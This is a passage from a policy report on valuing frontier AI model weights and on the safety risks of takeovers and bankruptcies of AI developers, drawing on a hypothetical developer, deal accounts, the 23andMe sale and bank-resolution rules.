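These figures are for a hold on using the model, not on closing the deal. If a regulator delayed the closing by three months, Larkfield would usually keep selling access and keep its earnings. The delay would cost money by postponing whatever the buyer could add. If the buyer could raise excess earnings from $40 million to $50 million a month, the delay would cost about $26 million, plus the cost of uncertainty for staff and customers.

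### Prices of licence-and-hire deals

The market approach starts from the price of a similar asset and adjusts for differences. A valuer might divide the similar asset's sale price by its revenue, then multiply that ratio by the revenue of the asset she is valuing. But there seems to be no public price for a sale of frontier model weights alone. The closest evidence comes from licence-and-hire deals, whose prices cover much more than weights.

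| Deal | Reported payment | What the buyer got |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, 2024 | About $650 million | Most of the staff, a non-exclusive licence and a waiver of claims over the hiring |
| Google and Character.AI, 2024 | $2.7 billion in cash | Two founders, some researchers and a non-exclusive licence |
| Google and Windsurf, 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder, several researchers and a non-exclusive licence |

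Press reports in 2024 divided Microsoft's payment to Inflection into about $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the waiver. By that split, Microsoft paid nothing for the staff, which is hard to believe, since it put them in charge of its consumer AI products. The two companies chose how to describe the payment and could have divided the same total differently.

Much of the $2.7 billion price of Google's deal with Character.AI may have been for one person, Noam Shazeer, a founder of Character.AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that people at Google widely saw his return to Google as the main reason for the deal. A valuer who treated the full sum as the price of Character.AI's models would considerably overestimate their value.

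Windsurf's price is weak evidence of what weights are worth because its coding tool relied heavily on other companies' models. Google's payment, reported in National Law Review's *How AI talent deals are testing Clayton Act Section 7*, may also have been partly for keeping the team away from a competitor. OpenAI had been in talks to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion before Google's deal. A few days after that deal, Cognition, which makes AI coding agents, bought the rest of the company, including its product and intellectual property.

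The buyers in these deals also didn't get exclusive use of the technology. A non-exclusive licence is normally worth less than ownership, because the seller can license the same model to someone else. A valuer would have to adjust for that, subtract the value of the staff, and allow for any benefit from weakening a competitor.

IVSC's *IVS (effective 31 January 2028) Exposure Draft* (2026), a proposed update to the international standards, would require valuers to consider adjusting for such differences. It also suggests that a different approach may be better if the important adjustments are based on judgement rather than numbers. By this test, the market approach would usually be a poor choice for frontier weights.

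### What company accounts record

A buyer's accounts can be more informative than a headline price because the buyer has to divide what it paid among the things it acquired. Alphabet, Google's parent company, recorded $2.7 billion of goodwill and $413 million of intangible assets for the Character.AI deal in 2024. Goodwill is the part of a price that accountants can't assign to any identifiable asset. It includes the value of the hired team, because under US accounting rules a company that buys a business can't record its workforce as a separate asset.

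The intangible assets made up about 13% of the total Alphabet recorded for the deal. Alphabet did not separate the model licence from any other intangible assets, so the licence accounted for at most that share. This doesn't show that frontier weights are cheap, because Google already had strong models and Character.AI could still license its technology to others.

Nvidia's deal with the chip start-up Groq shows a similar pattern. According to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), Nvidia recorded $14.4 billion of goodwill and $2.5 billion for developed technology, with the technology making up about 15% of the total. Because that technology was for chips, the deal is only indirect evidence of how model weights are valued, but it suggests that the low share at Character.AI was not peculiar to one set of accounts.

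SpaceX's purchase of xAI, by far the largest of these deals, is even less informative. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the deal, that it valued xAI at $250 billion. But SpaceX recorded no new goodwill or intangible assets, because Musk already controlled both companies and accounting rules for such deals keep assets at their old book values.

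SpaceX's restated accounts for the end of 2025, which include xAI and X, list only $1.5 billion of intangible assets other than goodwill. Companies generally have to record research spending as an expense when they incur it, so a model they train themselves may barely appear among their assets even if it is valuable.

*AI as IP*, by the consultancy J.S. Held, argues that companies can identify AI models and transfer them separately from goodwill. It cites data licences such as Dow Jones's deal with OpenAI, but those involve training data, not weights. AMD's next annual report may be more useful, because AMD will have to divide the roughly $8 billion it paid for World Labs among the assets it bought. However, AMD could group the models with other technology under one heading.

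### How quickly a model loses value

A model's weights don't wear out, but they can lose value quickly when a competitor releases a better model, because customers can switch within days. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) assumes that the value of one company's model falls when any competitor's improves. *Evolving the Productivity Equation* (2025) argues that new methods can make recent systems obsolete almost overnight. Neither gives a measured rate that a valuer could use for *d*.

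Falling prices give a rough idea of that rate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, found in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) that the price of using a model of a given ability fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, or about 17% to 43% a month.

Larkfield's earnings would probably shrink more slowly than its prices, because running costs fall too and lower prices attract more use. A monthly decline of 10% or 20% therefore looks reasonable but isn't well established. Epoch's figures include some very cheap models, and the fastest falls may not last.

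Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could end a model's earnings sooner. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, though the lag ranged from five to 22 months across tests. In October 2025, using a broader index of ability, it put the average lag at about three months. The two estimates used different methods, so the lag may not have shrunk by as much as the difference between them.

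If Larkfield's model lost all its excess earnings when an open model caught up, it would be worth $259 million with a 12-month lag but only $104 million with a three-month lag. In practice, some customers would keep paying for Larkfield's model because switching takes work and they may want its support or security. Others would point to the open model and ask for a lower price.

A model's value can also disappear suddenly. IVSC's draft notes that a better or cheaper alternative can abruptly replace some intangible assets. Suppose that after the first payment there is a 5% chance each month, on top of the steady 10% decline, that a new release ends Larkfield's excess earnings. Larkfield's model would then be worth $242 million instead of $333 million. The general formula is *C*/(1 + *r* − (1 − *d*)(1 − *h*)), where *h* is the monthly chance of sudden loss.

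### Copies, computing power and staff

A developer may not notice straight away that someone has stolen its weights, because it still has its own copy and customers keep paying. Even so, the risk of theft lowers the weights' value.

If a leak would end Larkfield's excess earnings and has a 1% chance of happening each month after the first payment, the formula for sudden loss gives a value of $310 million. Eliminating the risk would then be worth $23 million to the owner. Here, better security benefits both the owner and the public. But a valuer who assumed that nobody would ever steal the weights would not value them more highly because Larkfield had good security. These figures also exclude the harm a thief might do with the model.

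The weights also generate no revenue without computing power and people. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* warns that a model's value may collapse if key engineers leave, the buyer can't obtain the training data, or a licence for an underlying model ends with the sale. A valuer therefore has to decide whether to value the weights alone or together with the other assets needed to use them. The combined value may be easier to estimate, but it can't be used as the price of the weights alone.

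Even the servers are hard to value. Kroll's *Valuing AI Servers* explains that valuers mostly rely on cost, because few used AI servers are sold and new hardware quickly makes old servers less valuable. An error in the servers' value carries over to that of the weights through the charge for computing power.

### Uncertain ownership

A buyer pays less for a model if someone else might have a claim to it. Weights may not qualify for copyright or a patent, so owners mostly rely on trade-secret law, which protects information only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Baker Donelson notes that a company in financial trouble may have cut its security staff and could struggle to prove it took those steps. Poor security can therefore weaken a developer's legal rights as well as make theft more likely.

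A company that adapted another developer's model may own only its changes. The original licence may forbid a transfer, or it may end when the company changes owner. Licences for training data can have similar limits. Legal claims over that data can be expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

A regulator can order a company to delete a model. A 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models built with users' photos. If there were a 10% chance that Larkfield would have to delete its model immediately after a sale, a buyer would subtract at least 10% from the price. A legal review before closing could show that this discount should be smaller or larger.

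### Models that have never earned anything

Larkfield's unreleased checkpoint has no customers or revenue, so the valuer has to forecast whether and when it will be released. Suppose it would earn $40 million in its first month on sale and then lose 10% a month. It would be worth $333 million at launch, or $296 million today if the launch is six months away. With $30 million still to spend on training and tests, the checkpoint is worth about $177 million if it has a 70% chance of release and $88 million if it has a 40% chance.

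The unfinished cyber tests could therefore change the value more than the choice of discount rate would. A valuer might assume a 70% chance of release while the assessor reports that nobody yet knows whether the checkpoint is below the threshold. A regulator that received both reports should ask why the valuer was so confident. The valuer may have good evidence from earlier launches, or may have accepted the seller's forecast.

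IVSC's draft notes that intangible assets used in research can carry more risk than those used in existing products, which would justify a higher discount rate for an unreleased model. IVAS suggests considering another method when it is very uncertain whether an asset will ever earn money. For the checkpoint, that method would probably be replacement cost, though the checkpoint may have no use without Larkfield's filters, staff and sales channels.

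### How a dangerous ability can raise the price

Suppose the cyber tests show that the checkpoint can find unknown flaws in widely used software. Security companies might pay Larkfield an extra $10 million a month for this ability. At a discount rate of 2% and a decline of 10%, that would add about $83 million to the model's value at launch. Even an honest buyer could pay more for the ability that led the assessor to recommend a separate network.

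At the same rates, a valuer who assumed the buyer would drop filters and monitoring costing $3 million a month would add another $25 million to the valuation. That valuation would be too high if customers left or regulators intervened as a result. A regulator should therefore ask whether the valuer assumed the existing safeguards would continue.

A dangerous ability can lower a model's value if the developer or a government restricts its use. The Commerce Department's export order of June 2026 cost Anthropic more than two weeks of revenue from Fable 5. A buyer that expected similar orders would offer less for a model with strong cyber abilities. There seems to be no published study of actual deals that compares this loss with the value a dangerous ability can add, so the claim that danger can raise a model's price rests on reasoning alone.

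### Harm that buyers don't pay for

A model's price leaves out most of the harm it could do to people who are neither its owners nor its customers. Suppose the checkpoint's cyber ability creates a 0.5% chance each month of an attack that costs outsiders $5 billion, for an expected harm of $25 million a month. If the risk also fades by 10% a month as software companies fix the flaws, the present value of the harm is $208 million at the same discount rate, compared with the $83 million the ability would add to the price.

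Outsiders can also benefit without paying. Security companies might use the model to find and repair flaws that criminals would otherwise exploit, making people safer even if they had never heard of Larkfield. If these unpaid benefits were worth more than $125 million, the ability would do more good than harm. An ordinary valuation would include neither the benefits nor the harm.

Gertz and Kilcrease (2026), in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, expect the pressure for safety to depend on who the customers are. Companies and governments tend to avoid risk and may pay for safer products. Consumers often know less about the risks, and some of the harm falls on other people. A developer that uses a model only internally has no customers to demand safety. A takeover can move a model from one of these uses to another, which may change the incentive to protect outsiders.

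Gertz and Kilcrease recommend disclosure rules, clearer legal liability, insurance and government purchasing as ways to make companies take more account of these costs. Liability has the most direct effect on a model's price. In the cyber example, the ability adds $10 million in earnings and causes $25 million in harm, so it would stop adding to the price if the owner expected to pay at least 40% of the harm.

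But a company can't pay more than it has. If everything Larkfield owned were worth $500 million, it could cover only a tenth of a $5 billion loss. Its expected payment would be $2.5 million a month, well below the $10 million it earned from the ability. The ability would stay profitable even if the law made Larkfield fully liable, unless Larkfield also had to carry enough insurance.

A large cloud company could pay the full $5 billion, so it would have more reason than Larkfield to limit the ability or keep strict safeguards. It might therefore be a safer owner in this respect, provided the courts could make it pay. This advantage could disappear if it kept Larkfield as a separate subsidiary, because a parent company generally doesn't have to cover a subsidiary's debts.

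## When the developer being sold is failing

A developer that runs out of money still has its model weights, but it may be unable to pay the people who guard them. Safety staff also lose their main financial reason to stay, because their shares are probably worthless. Some may leave months before the company admits it is in trouble.

Control of a failing developer may pass to someone who has never handled an AI model. In the United States, a company that reorganises under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code usually keeps its managers. One that liquidates under Chapter 7 hands everything to a trustee, typically a lawyer or an accountant, and normally stops trading. In both cases, creditors come first. A judge will generally approve a sale that has a sound business reason and followed a fair process, and nobody is responsible for asking whether the buyer will keep the developer's safety filters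 running.

Creditors want a quick sale because the company spends money every day while the model loses value. If Larkfield's excess earnings shrank by 10% a month, they would fall by almost half during six months in court. Bankruptcy law also shortens the initial waiting period in a US merger review from 30 days to 15. An assessor would have half the time she had at a healthy Larkfield, and some of the engineers she needed to interview would already have left.

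### What a bankrupt developer can sell

No frontier developer appears to have gone through bankruptcy court yet, so the law has to be inferred from other cases. When a company files for bankruptcy, its property becomes the "estate", but filing gives it no new rights. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues warn in *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* that a company which only paid for access to another developer's model may have little to sell. They deliberately exclude companies that build and run their own models, the case most relevant here.

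A developer that trained its own weights probably owns them as a trade secret, provided it kept them secure. The sale can endanger that secrecy, because bidders will want to test the model and each copy given to a bidder could leak. The trustee could instead let bidders query the model through a restricted interface.

The company's old messages and records also need protection. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset*, some buyers now look for failed companies' chat archives, code discussions and model evaluation records to use as training data. A frontier developer's archives could describe training methods, security gaps and successful attempts to get past the safeguards. Selling these records could be dangerous even if the model weights stayed secure.

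A failing developer may not be able to sell everything its model depends on, because a company generally can't transfer a non-exclusive patent or copyright licence without the licensor's consent. Courts disagree about whether a bankrupt company can even keep such a licence for its own use. Under the "actual test", it can if it doesn't plan to transfer the licence, but under the stricter "hypothetical test", it can't keep a licence that it would have no right to transfer, even if it plans no transfer. Many AI companies are based in California and incorporated in Delaware, and the federal appeals courts covering those states both use the stricter test. Unlike any safety regulator, the owner of an important dataset could therefore block a rescue or demand a high price for its consent.

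The rules give more protection to companies that have licensed the developer's own technology. A licensee can usually keep its rights by continuing to pay, and Baker Donelson thinks this would probably apply to a licence for weights protected as trade secrets. A licensee would still have its copy even if the weights were sold to a careful buyer.

Some customers also want a third party to hold a copy of the model's weights in escrow and release it if the developer becomes insolvent. This protects businesses that rely on the model, but it would put new copies into circulation without the filters on the developer's servers, when the developer is least able to watch for misuse. An assessor should look for escrow clauses well before a developer fails.

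The buyer usually takes the assets "free and clear", meaning that earlier claims attach to the money it paid, not to the assets. If Larkfield's model had helped criminals attack a hospital before the sale, the hospital could claim a share of the proceeds but usually couldn't sue the buyer. Spencer Fane cautions that this protection covers the debtor's past acts but not the buyer's own later use of a model. A buyer that removed the filters could still be liable for attacks that followed.

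The bankruptcy of Builder.ai, a start-up that sold AI-assisted app development, could have tested some of these rules. Its parent company entered Chapter 7 in Delaware in June 2025, but the case mainly concerned allegations of fraud and exaggerated claims about its AI. Baker Donelson concludes that it did little to settle how courts will treat weights, datasets or AI licences. Chafetz and colleagues draw the lesson that bankruptcy lawyers should bring in technical experts early to check what AI a company really has. A safety assessor at a frontier developer would worry more about models missing from the company's inventory than about the company having less AI than it claimed, which was the concern at Builder.ai.

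### The sale of 23andMe

The nearest precedent for using an outside expert comes from the bankruptcy of 23andMe, a genetic testing company that had about 13 million customers. It filed in March 2025, after hackers had taken data on roughly seven million people. Like model weights, genetic data is easy to copy, and nobody can recall a leaked copy.

When a bankrupt company wants to sell personal data contrary to its privacy policy, US law requires a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise the court on the sale. 23andMe first asked the court to rule that it didn't need one, then offered to hire its own "data representative". Federal and state officials wanted someone independent of the company, and 23andMe agreed to an ombudsman in late April, as Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Agrees to Back a Privacy Advocate for Customer DNA Data* (2025) reported.

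The ombudsman, law professor Neil Richards, filed his report 43 days after the court ordered his appointment. He was not certain whether the sale would keep 23andMe's privacy promises, and he could not rule out that it would break state law. He wanted the company to get each customer's express consent before transferring their data. If it did not, he suggested that the buyer be allowed to hold the data but not use it until customers agreed.

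Bidding for 23andMe opened at $52 million and ended at $305 million, according to the *Memorandum Opinion* of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri. TTAM, a nonprofit that co-founder Anne Wojcicki had set up to buy the business, won. More than 30 states objected at first. Many settled or stood aside, but California, Texas and three others argued that their genetic-privacy laws required customers' consent.

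Judge Brian Walsh agreed with the states that bankruptcy does not generally free a company from state limits on what it can sell. He still approved the sale because 23andMe would first move the data into a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary's shares to TTAM. In his reading, the transfer needed no consent because the data stayed within the corporate family, and the state laws did not regulate the sale of shares.

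Walsh also declined to impose the consent rule himself. He reasoned that customers would be dealing with the same business and staff, and that TTAM might abandon the purchase if it had to ask every customer for consent. The parties could also switch to a reorganisation plan that needed no consent. Switching would cost the estate perhaps $20 million, a figure he found plausible but poorly documented, and customers would lose the extra privacy terms TTAM had offered. He declined to impose a duty to act in customers' best interests as well, because he had no way to set up a body to interpret and enforce it.

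The sale still came with limits. The Missouri Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Secures Privacy Protections In Sale Of 23andMe* (2025), lists a lasting right for customers to delete their data, restrictions on resale, a ban on sharing data with certain foreign buyers, an expert advisory board and reports to the state on request. According to the press release, these terms resulted from the states' objections. If so, the states achieved more by bargaining than the ombudsman did with his main recommendation, though his report may have strengthened their position.

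This was also an unusually easy case because the buyer was the founder, the staff stayed, and nobody new was to get access to the data. A group of states made its consent conditional on facts like these, and several reserved the right to object if the data went to the runner-up, the drug company Regeneron. A judge would have fewer such assurances in a sale of model weights to an unfamiliar buyer.

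The scrutiny also depended on somebody asking for it. Walsh noted that another genetic-testing company, Invitae, sold its data through a bankruptcy court in 2024 without an ombudsman, because nobody had requested one or objected on privacy grounds.

California kept challenging the sale but failed to stop it before it closed. A district judge doubted that the state could show the injury it needed to bring a challenge, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal*. An appeals court then refused to halt the sale, which closed about two weeks after Walsh approved it, according to *23andMe wins Eighth Circuit decision allowing sale to move forward*, by the company's lawyers at Paul, Weiss. In September 2025 California was still asking a court to undo the sale, according to *23andMe's Ch. 11 Sale Flouted State Privacy Law, Calif. Says* (Geoghegan, 2025).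 If a sale included model weights, a victory that late would achieve little, because the buyer would have had months to copy them. A safety group with no claim on the company would probably find it even harder than California did to get a hearing.

### An ombudsman for model weights

A bankruptcy court can already appoint an examiner to investigate a failing developer. Since a 2024 appeals ruling in the bankruptcy of the crypto exchange FTX, courts in Delaware must appoint one in a large Chapter 11 case if a creditor asks. Examiners usually look for fraud and mismanagement, but a judge could ask one to check the security of the model weights.

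The patient care ombudsman may be a better model than the examiner or the privacy ombudsman. When a hospital goes bankrupt, the court must normally order the appointment of one within 30 days. The ombudsman monitors the quality of care, reports at least every 60 days and must tell the court immediately if care is getting much worse. A similar official at Larkfield could monitor the access lists and the security team throughout the case, instead of arriving shortly before the sale.

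Congress would have to write such a role into law, and the 23andMe case suggests what to avoid. The duty to appoint a privacy ombudsman depends on the company's own policy on the day it files for bankruptcy, so a company can avoid the duty by loosening its policy the day before. A rule for model weights should depend on something the developer can't rewrite, such as the computing power used in training. It would also have to cover share sales, licences, transfers to subsidiaries and reorganisation plans, or the parties would choose a type of deal it didn't cover.

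The buyer should bear the burden of showing that it can keep the weights secure and maintain the safeguards. A court can approve a sale of personal data if nobody has shown that the sale would break the law. If the same test applied to safety, a court could approve the sale of any checkpoint that nobody had finished testing.

An ombudsman would also need a standard to apply. Richards could compare the 23andMe sale with state genetic-privacy laws, but almost no laws restrict who may own model weights, apart from the reviews of foreign buyers described earlier. The ombudsman would also need the power to stop new copying of the weights during the case, and money to pay security staff, protected from other creditors' claims.

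Even then, somebody else would have to enforce the conditions after closing. Walsh acknowledged that once the sale had closed, his court would have no jurisdiction over the assets and could do nothing to guarantee the data's protection. For model weights, the enforcer would have to be a permanent regulator.

### What the rules for failing banks offer

Since the 2008 financial crisis, authorities in Europe have had special powers to sell a failing bank, or part of it, over a weekend. Before they act, an independent valuer has to estimate what the bank's assets and debts are worth. If there is no time for a full valuation, they can use a provisional one that includes a buffer for further losses. Afterwards, an independent valuer works out what shareholders and creditors would have received in an ordinary insolvency, and a fund pays anyone who did worse.

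The sale of Spain's Banco Popular in June 2017 shows how rough a provisional valuation can be. Deloitte had about two weeks, and its estimates ranged from plus €1.3 billion to minus €8.2 billion. The authorities sold the bank to Santander for €1 and finally decided in March 2020 that they owed the former investors nothing. Deloitte also did the later comparison, and investors argued unsuccessfully in an EU court that it was not independent enough.

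No law applies a similar procedure to AI developers, but each step could have an equivalent:

| Rule for failing banks | Possible version for a failing developer |
|---|---|
| Independent valuation before the authority acts | A list of models and copies, and the main safety findings, alongside a price |
| Provisional valuation when time is short | A freeze on copying within a day, an inventory within a week, and model tests later |
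| Later check against an ordinary insolvency | Compensation if the authority turned down a higher bid that a liquidator could have taken |
| Plan written in advance | Names of the people who hold the encryption keys, a minimum security team, and money set aside to pay it |

The later check could make it expensive to choose a safer buyer. Suppose a careless company bids $200 million for Larkfield's weights and a careful one bids $150 million. If the authority chose the careful buyer, creditors would get $50 million less than from a liquidator who took the top bid, and someone would have to compensate them. But if the law had already barred unsafe buyers, the liquidator couldn't have taken the $200 million either, and creditors would be owed no compensation. Lenders would know in advance that they wouldn't be compensated, and might charge developers more.

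Advance plans are probably the most useful part of bank resolution to borrow, because a developer can write one while its experts still work there. Funding the plan matters as much as writing it. If guarding Larkfield's weights cost $2 million a month, a reserve of $12 million would cover six months, but it would have to be protected from lenders' claims. A plan can still fail in practice. Swiss authorities had one for winding up Credit Suisse, but in March 2023 arranged a takeover by UBS instead.

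The comparison with banks doesn't hold for model weights, because weights can be copied. An authority can finish transferring a bank's loans by changing the ownership records, after which the new owner collects the repayments and the old bank can't. When an authority transfers model weights, an old copy still works as well as before, whether it is on a forgotten backup drive, at a licensee or with a former employee. The authority would have to find all the copies, and could never be quite sure it had.

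### Britain's special administrations

Britain has another way of protecting the public when a company fails, called special administration. In *A Critical Review of UK Special Administrations and Their Alternatives*, Parry, Vaccari and Chapagain count 21 of these regimes outside finance, for providers of services such as water, energy and rail. The administrator has to serve a public purpose as well as the creditors, and the government funds the process and covers the administrator's liabilities. Because the government recovers its funding ahead of other creditors, Parry, Vaccari and Chapagain don't regard it as a bailout.

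That protection from liability could matter to a failing AI developer. Parry and colleagues found that private administrators have refused to take on companies with uncertain safety or environmental liabilities. Several large failed companies, including British Steel, therefore went into compulsory liquidation under a public official, whose legal task is to sell assets. An administrator might likewise refuse to take on an untested model checkpoint because the liabilities are uncertain.

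None of the 21 regimes covers digital infrastructure. Parry and colleagues consider this omission unjustified and propose one regime for any company whose failure would seriously threaten public welfare. A frontier developer might qualify, although special administration exists mainly to keep a service running when customers have no alternative, and most users of an AI model can switch to another. At Larkfield, the administrator's priority would be to keep security and monitoring going, even if they shut down the product.

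### Deleting weights or keeping them

Larkfield may not find an acceptable buyer for its unreleased checkpoint. Deleting it would be safest for the public, but creditors could object to losing an asset that might be worth tens of millions of dollars. People harmed by a model may also need that exact version to prove their case in court.

If a developer encrypts every copy of the files, it can make them unreadable by destroying the keys, which is faster and more reliable than wiping each disk. Any copy that somebody made without encryption would still be readable. An assessor can watch the developer destroy the keys and can check the known storage systems, but she can't certify that no other copy exists.

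A compromise would be to keep one encrypted copy of the checkpoint offline and split the key between the trustee and a public body, so that neither could decrypt the copy alone. They could delete it when the lawsuits ended or a court-set deadline passed. Creditors would keep a chance of selling the checkpoint, though it would lose value every month. The arrangement would work only if the developer had deleted its other copies.

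The worst outcome might be for the trustee to abandon the model. A trustee can abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth, which could describe an outdated model with a large security bill. The Supreme Court limited this power in 1986 in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey*, a case about contaminated waste oil. The trustee had abandoned a site in New York, withdrawn its guards and shut down its fire-suppression system. The Court ruled that a trustee can't abandon property in breach of state laws that reasonably protect public health or safety from identified hazards.

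*Midlantic* would help with dangerous weights only if there were a relevant law to breach. A state could enact a short statute requiring anyone who holds certain weights to secure or destroy them. This would probably be easier to pass than a full ombudsman scheme, and it would also apply outside bankruptcy.

### When a developer can't pay for the harm

A company close to failure has less reason to be careful, because its owners have little left to lose. Suppose Larkfield is worth $300 million and owes $400 million. If it were sold today, its shareholders would get nothing. If it released the untested checkpoint instead, it might have a 50% chance of being worth $600 million and a 50% chance of being worth nothing. The company would be worth no more on average, but the shareholders' expected payout would rise from zero to $100 million, while the creditors' would fall from $300 million to $200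 million. Any harm to outsiders would be an additional loss.

If the gamble failed, the people harmed would be paid only after some other creditors. Suppose the weights sell for $200 million, the case costs $10 million, and a lender with a claim on the weights takes $150 million. That leaves $40 million for everyone else. If victims of a cyberattack are owed $300 million and other unsecured creditors $100 million, each group gets 10% of what it is owed, so the victims share $30 million.

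In 2025, Walsh hoped that the sale of 23andMe might pay all creditors in full. A year later, 42 attorneys general settled their claims over the data breach for $18 million, because the estate had limited funds and many other claims to pay. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison reaches multistate settlement of bankruptcy claims against 23andMe* (2026) also mentions a $47 million settlement for consumers. Together, the two settlements come to about $9 for each of the 6.9 million people affected, before any lawyers' fees.

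California had sued separately. In July 2026 Walsh ruled that it could not seek money from the former 23andMe but could seek other remedies, according to Insurance Journal's *California Cannot Seek Damages From 23andMe Successor Over 2023 Data Breach* (2026). Those remedies may have little effect on a company that has already sold its business.

Compulsory insurance could provide money that doesn't depend on the developer's own finances. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurers can also make companies safer by inspecting them and charging riskier ones more. Insurance can also make companies less safe, because they lose less when something goes wrong, and Trout accepts that insurers don't always prevent this. He proposes compulsory cover for catastrophic risks only, ideally from a specialised insurer that the main developers own jointly. A developer could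 not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research.

An ordinary policy could still end before anyone makes a claim. A company short of cash may stop paying premiums, and many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. A thief who copied Larkfield's weights in its last month might wait a year before using them. To be covered for that harm, Larkfield would need to have paid in advance for insurance that continued after it closed.

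## Should a deal have to wait for an assessment?

A law could bar anyone from taking control of a frontier developer until an independent assessor had examined the developer's safety position and the buyer's plans, and a regulator had read the report. The case for such a law depends on four premises: that who controls a developer affects safety, that somebody can foresee the effect, that an assessor can detect it in time, and that acting before the deal closes works better than acting afterwards.

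### What has been proposed so far

No law or published proposal appears to require an independent safety assessment before a deal. The closest law is New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the state's business code that takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred". The statement lists the company's main owners and contacts but no safety information. In a share purchase the same company still owns the model, so the change in its list of owners might be the only reason the developer would have to renew the statement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

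Developers' proposals deal with models, not takeovers. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would require yearly outside audits of large developers and a government evaluation of the most capable models before release. The evaluator could recommend changes but not block a release. By contrast, Anthropic suggested in October that California's attorney general should be able to ask a court to pause a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophe, according to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI's recommendations to the governor did not support such court orders.

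### Does a new owner make a difference?

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should regulate large developers as organisations instead of regulating each model. They think frontier AI is more like banking than drug manufacturing, because a bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail, while a drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later. One of their examples is a developer that secretly abolishes an internal body meant to guard against risks. A new owner could do the same, so their argument supports the first premise, although they were writing about regulation in general.

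But existing owners weaken safety commitments too. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, compares an earlier Anthropic safety framework with a later, separate companion document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. In the earlier framework, Anthropic expected sample-based audits of security controls and periodic tests by well-known outside experts. The later document says only that controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anthropic also dropped a commitment to delete model weights in certain circumstances, which it didn't mention when it announced that it was giving up hard unilateral commitments in general. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argues in Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies should not both write their safety standards and check their own compliance.

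The six earlier deals don't settle whether takeovers make such changes more likely. The first premise can hold without that claim, because a takeover can change who decides on releases, access and staffing all at once. A takeover also gives a regulator unusual leverage, since the companies want permission to close the deal. But the evidence gives no reason to presume a buyer will be worse than the current owner, and a regulator that watched only takeovers would miss much of the problem.

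### Predicting what the buyer will do

A buyer may not have decided what to do with the safety team, or may later change its mind. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, nobody could have predicted that Google would drop its ban on weapons work eleven years later, or that it would come to have one of the better-regarded safety frameworks.

Predictions about the first few months are more realistic. A buyer often knows by the time it signs which networks it will connect, who will run the developer and which products it wants to launch. Larkfield's buyer had a date for connecting the networks. A regulator can also look at how the buyer treated the last company it bought, whether it reported its own security incidents promptly, and whether its safety framework covers the same dangers as the seller's.

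None of this would have predicted the nine resignations at Larkfield. The second premise therefore supports conditions on early, specific steps, such as connecting a network, but gives little support to a verdict on whether a company will be a responsible owner for the next decade.

### Too few assessors, or too many audits

An assessor with 30 days can reach only the lowest of the four assurance levels described earlier. Only a few hundred people do this work full-time, but the number of deals is small. If four deals a year each needed six people for a month, the work would take two person-years. Having the right six people free when a deal was announced would be harder, so a regulator would need standing contracts with several organisations.

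Money is less of a problem. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that a draft federal bill would give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year to set standards and oversee private auditors. Four assessments at $600,000 each would cost 2.4% of that annual budget.

Another objection is that routine audits will make a special one unnecessary. California can already fine developers up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own frameworks, according to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill introduced in July, would add an annual independent audit for large developers, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commission outside reviews of whether they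 follow their frameworks.

These audits would cover much of what the assessor needs to know about the seller. But a compliance audit measures a company against its own framework, which a new owner can rewrite. It also doesn't cover the buyer's plans, and an annual audit could be eleven months old when a deal is signed. If the law required routine audits, the assessor could concentrate on the buyer and might need two weeks instead of four, which is a good reason to introduce the audits first.

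### Why the order of events matters

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to require government approval for developing or releasing frontier models, observes that anyone who obtains a model's weights is in practically the same position as someone who trained it. A regulator can order a buyer to return shares, but it can't be sure of recovering every copy of the weights. Engineers who resigned because of the deal may not come back either.

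*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that an irreversible decision is under control only if someone can stop it beforehand. It adds that outside evaluators of AI companies can currently warn but not stop anything. The paper is about building and releasing models, but its reasoning applies at least as well to handing over model weights.

Some steps in a takeover can be reversed. A regulator can order a new owner to restore a filter or hire more testers, and it will know more about the owner's behaviour six months after closing. The argument for acting before closing is therefore strongest for access to weights and for key staff, and weak for matters such as how often the company publishes reports.

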